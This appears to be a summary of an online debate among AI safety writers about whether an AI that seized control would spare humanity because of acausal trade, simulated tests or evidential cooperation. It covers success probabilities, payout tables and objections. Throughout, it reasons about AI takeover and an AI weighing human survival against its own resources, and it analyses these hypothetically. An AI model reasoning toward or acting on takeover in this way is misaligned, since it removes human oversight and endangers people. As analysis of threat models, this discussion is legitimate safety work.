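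A commenter imagined that the AI could also take over, then simulate its younger self many times and reward the copies that ignored humans. Matolcsi answered that simulations take few resources to run and that the rewards matter more. Some humans would give several planets to save one Earth, but an AI that cares only about how many planets it gets wouldn't offer that many to get one back.

### How many worlds succeed?

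Habryka finds acausal trade a better argument for human survival than kindness, but he points out that humans must succeed somewhere before they have anything to offer. He calls such trades a multiplier on success, so they are worth very little if success is very rare.

The multiplier can be worked out for an AI that cares equally about resources in every world. Let s be the share of worlds that keep control of their AI, and let C be the fraction of its resources that each victorious AI gives up to spare people. If each successful civilisation pays out a fraction P of its own resources, the AIs gain from the arrangement when sP is greater than (1 − s)C, or

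P > C × (1 − s) / s

The table shows what each successful civilisation would have to pay, using Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies slip out of reach.

| Share of worlds that succeed | To cover a month's delay | To cover a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| One in ten | 1.5 × 10^-10 | 1.8 × 10^-9 |
| One in a thousand | 1.7 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| One in a million | 0.0017% | 0.02% |
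| One in ten billion | 17% | More than it has |

Matolcsi thinks people would readily give as much as about one part in ten million. That would make up for a year's delay if at least one world in 500 succeeded, or a month's delay if at least one in 6,000 did.

Soares suspects that success is far rarer than this among worlds close to ours. He thinks nearly all of them probably succeed or nearly all fail, even if nobody knows which, so if ours fails, almost every world that recently split from it would fail too. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, humans in the worlds that succeeded could offer everything they had and still struggle to buy one star for those in the worlds that failed.

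Many worlds then add few chances, just as many AI systems do if they share a training method.

Matolcsi replied that the helpers could also come from a world that split from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea. Soares sees a trade-off. People in a world that split from ours recently would care most about saving us, because we would be nearly the same people, but almost all of them are dead too. More of the civilisations that split off long ago succeeded, but they have less reason to choose us from the enormous number of worlds that failed.

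Matolcsi and Greenblatt also doubted that success could be as rare as 75 coin flips suggest. They argued that quantum chance decades ago could have decided whether Soares was born. If his work reduces the risk of a takeover by even one in ten billion, such chance events already save a far larger share of worlds than 75 coin flips would imply. Greenblatt admitted that one in ten billion would still be a poor basis for trade, as the last row of the table shows. Soares said the figure of 75 fit branches from a few years ago much better than branches from fifty years ago.

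Matolcsi did change Soares's mind on another point. Soares had argued that simulators would seldom simulate the right AI, because they couldn't guess which of countless possible AIs had won in some other world. Matolcsi replied that an AI that has just taken over doesn't know how common its own kind is either, so each kind can expect to gain if simulators copy the kinds in the proportions in which they arise. Simulators could even wait for a real civilisation nearby to lose control of its AI, then simulate that one. Soares conceded this in a later exchange, but noted that such neighbours wouldn't need to pretend anything was a simulation. They could buy the people from the AI, which is ordinary trade with aliens again.

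One commenter extended the idea of trade between branches to people who left no usable record. Someone could fill a file at random and run it as a mind. The chance of recreating any particular dead person is tiny, but if the survivors in every branch did this, each dead person would come back in some branch. This would console only people who think that an exact match is the same person even if nothing connects it to the one who died.

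### Would anyone pay?

Successful humans might have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi admits that the plan is a bad deal for total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible anywhere, because it gives away several planets to save one. Soares adds that one large civilisation may be worth more than two that are half the size. Friendly aliens also have little reason to trade for space with a paperclip maker, because they can create flourishing lives with the fewest resources in universes where a friendly AI is already in charge.

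A promise made today may not help. Wei Dai compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich. The adult will ignore the vow. Matolcsi replied that the adult would probably keep a promise to spend one part in a hundred million. Dai wasn't persuaded because, although rich people today hardly notice small sums, people with a galaxy each might value every extra planet as much as the last.

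But the plan needs only a small minority of people to agree. Matolcsi calculates that if the universe were divided equally among everyone now alive, 80 people could together supply one part in a hundred million of it. Greenblatt also thinks it could be enough if a tiny fraction of potential benefactors were willing. Of eight billion people who had narrowly escaped a takeover, at least 80 would probably want to help those who hadn't. But the others might forbid it. One commenter also warned against committing to any such scheme now, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous.

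### Would the AI listen?

An AI could understand the argument and still not act on it. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a real planet for simulators it has never seen. Plenty of shrewd people would refuse too. An AI might also think of so many possible simulators, all wanting different things, that it ignores them all.

Developers' training and competition between AIs won't necessarily produce systems that take acausal trade seriously. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent can do best by its own standards through such reasoning without gaining more resources where it is. The simulations partly address this, because an AI that cares only about what its own actions cause might still care about a prize it could win if it is being tested in a simulation. Soares thinks the number of simulations makes no difference to an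 ideal reasoner. Matolcsi agrees, but thinks the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner.

If several AIs held power, there would be more chances for one of them to accept the argument. That AI would then act much like one that cared about humans, even if it didn't. But it would have to protect people from the other AIs, and a reward of ten planets from the simulators wouldn't be enough if the others wanted 20 galaxies in return for slowing their industry. The simulators would have to offer far more, and the AI would have to guess that they had. If all the AIs accepted the argument, none would need compensation from the rest. Unlike revival, this could save people before they died.

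### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Matolcsi thinks that if people on Earth would spend resources to rescue others, this is evidence that civilisations elsewhere would do the same for them. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and claims some of the credit, because he would do the same if he were big and strong.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds applies Matolcsi's idea to any agents that reason alike, and it needs neither simulations nor a particular trading partner. A big enough universe contains many agents that make decisions in nearly the same way as a given AI but want different things. If the AI decides to do something small for their values, that is evidence that they have probably decided to do something small for its values. The AI doesn't cause them to help, but it can expect to be better off if agents like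 it are considerate. If enough of those agents want weak creatures left alive, the AI can be considerate by sparing humans, which takes few of its resources. For this to work, the AI must treat its own choices as evidence about choices it can't affect, and it must care what happens in places it will never see. It must also believe that many of the agents who resemble it, and not just kind agents in general, would mind if humans died. If it expected most of them to want something else, such as more computers, it would provide that instead.
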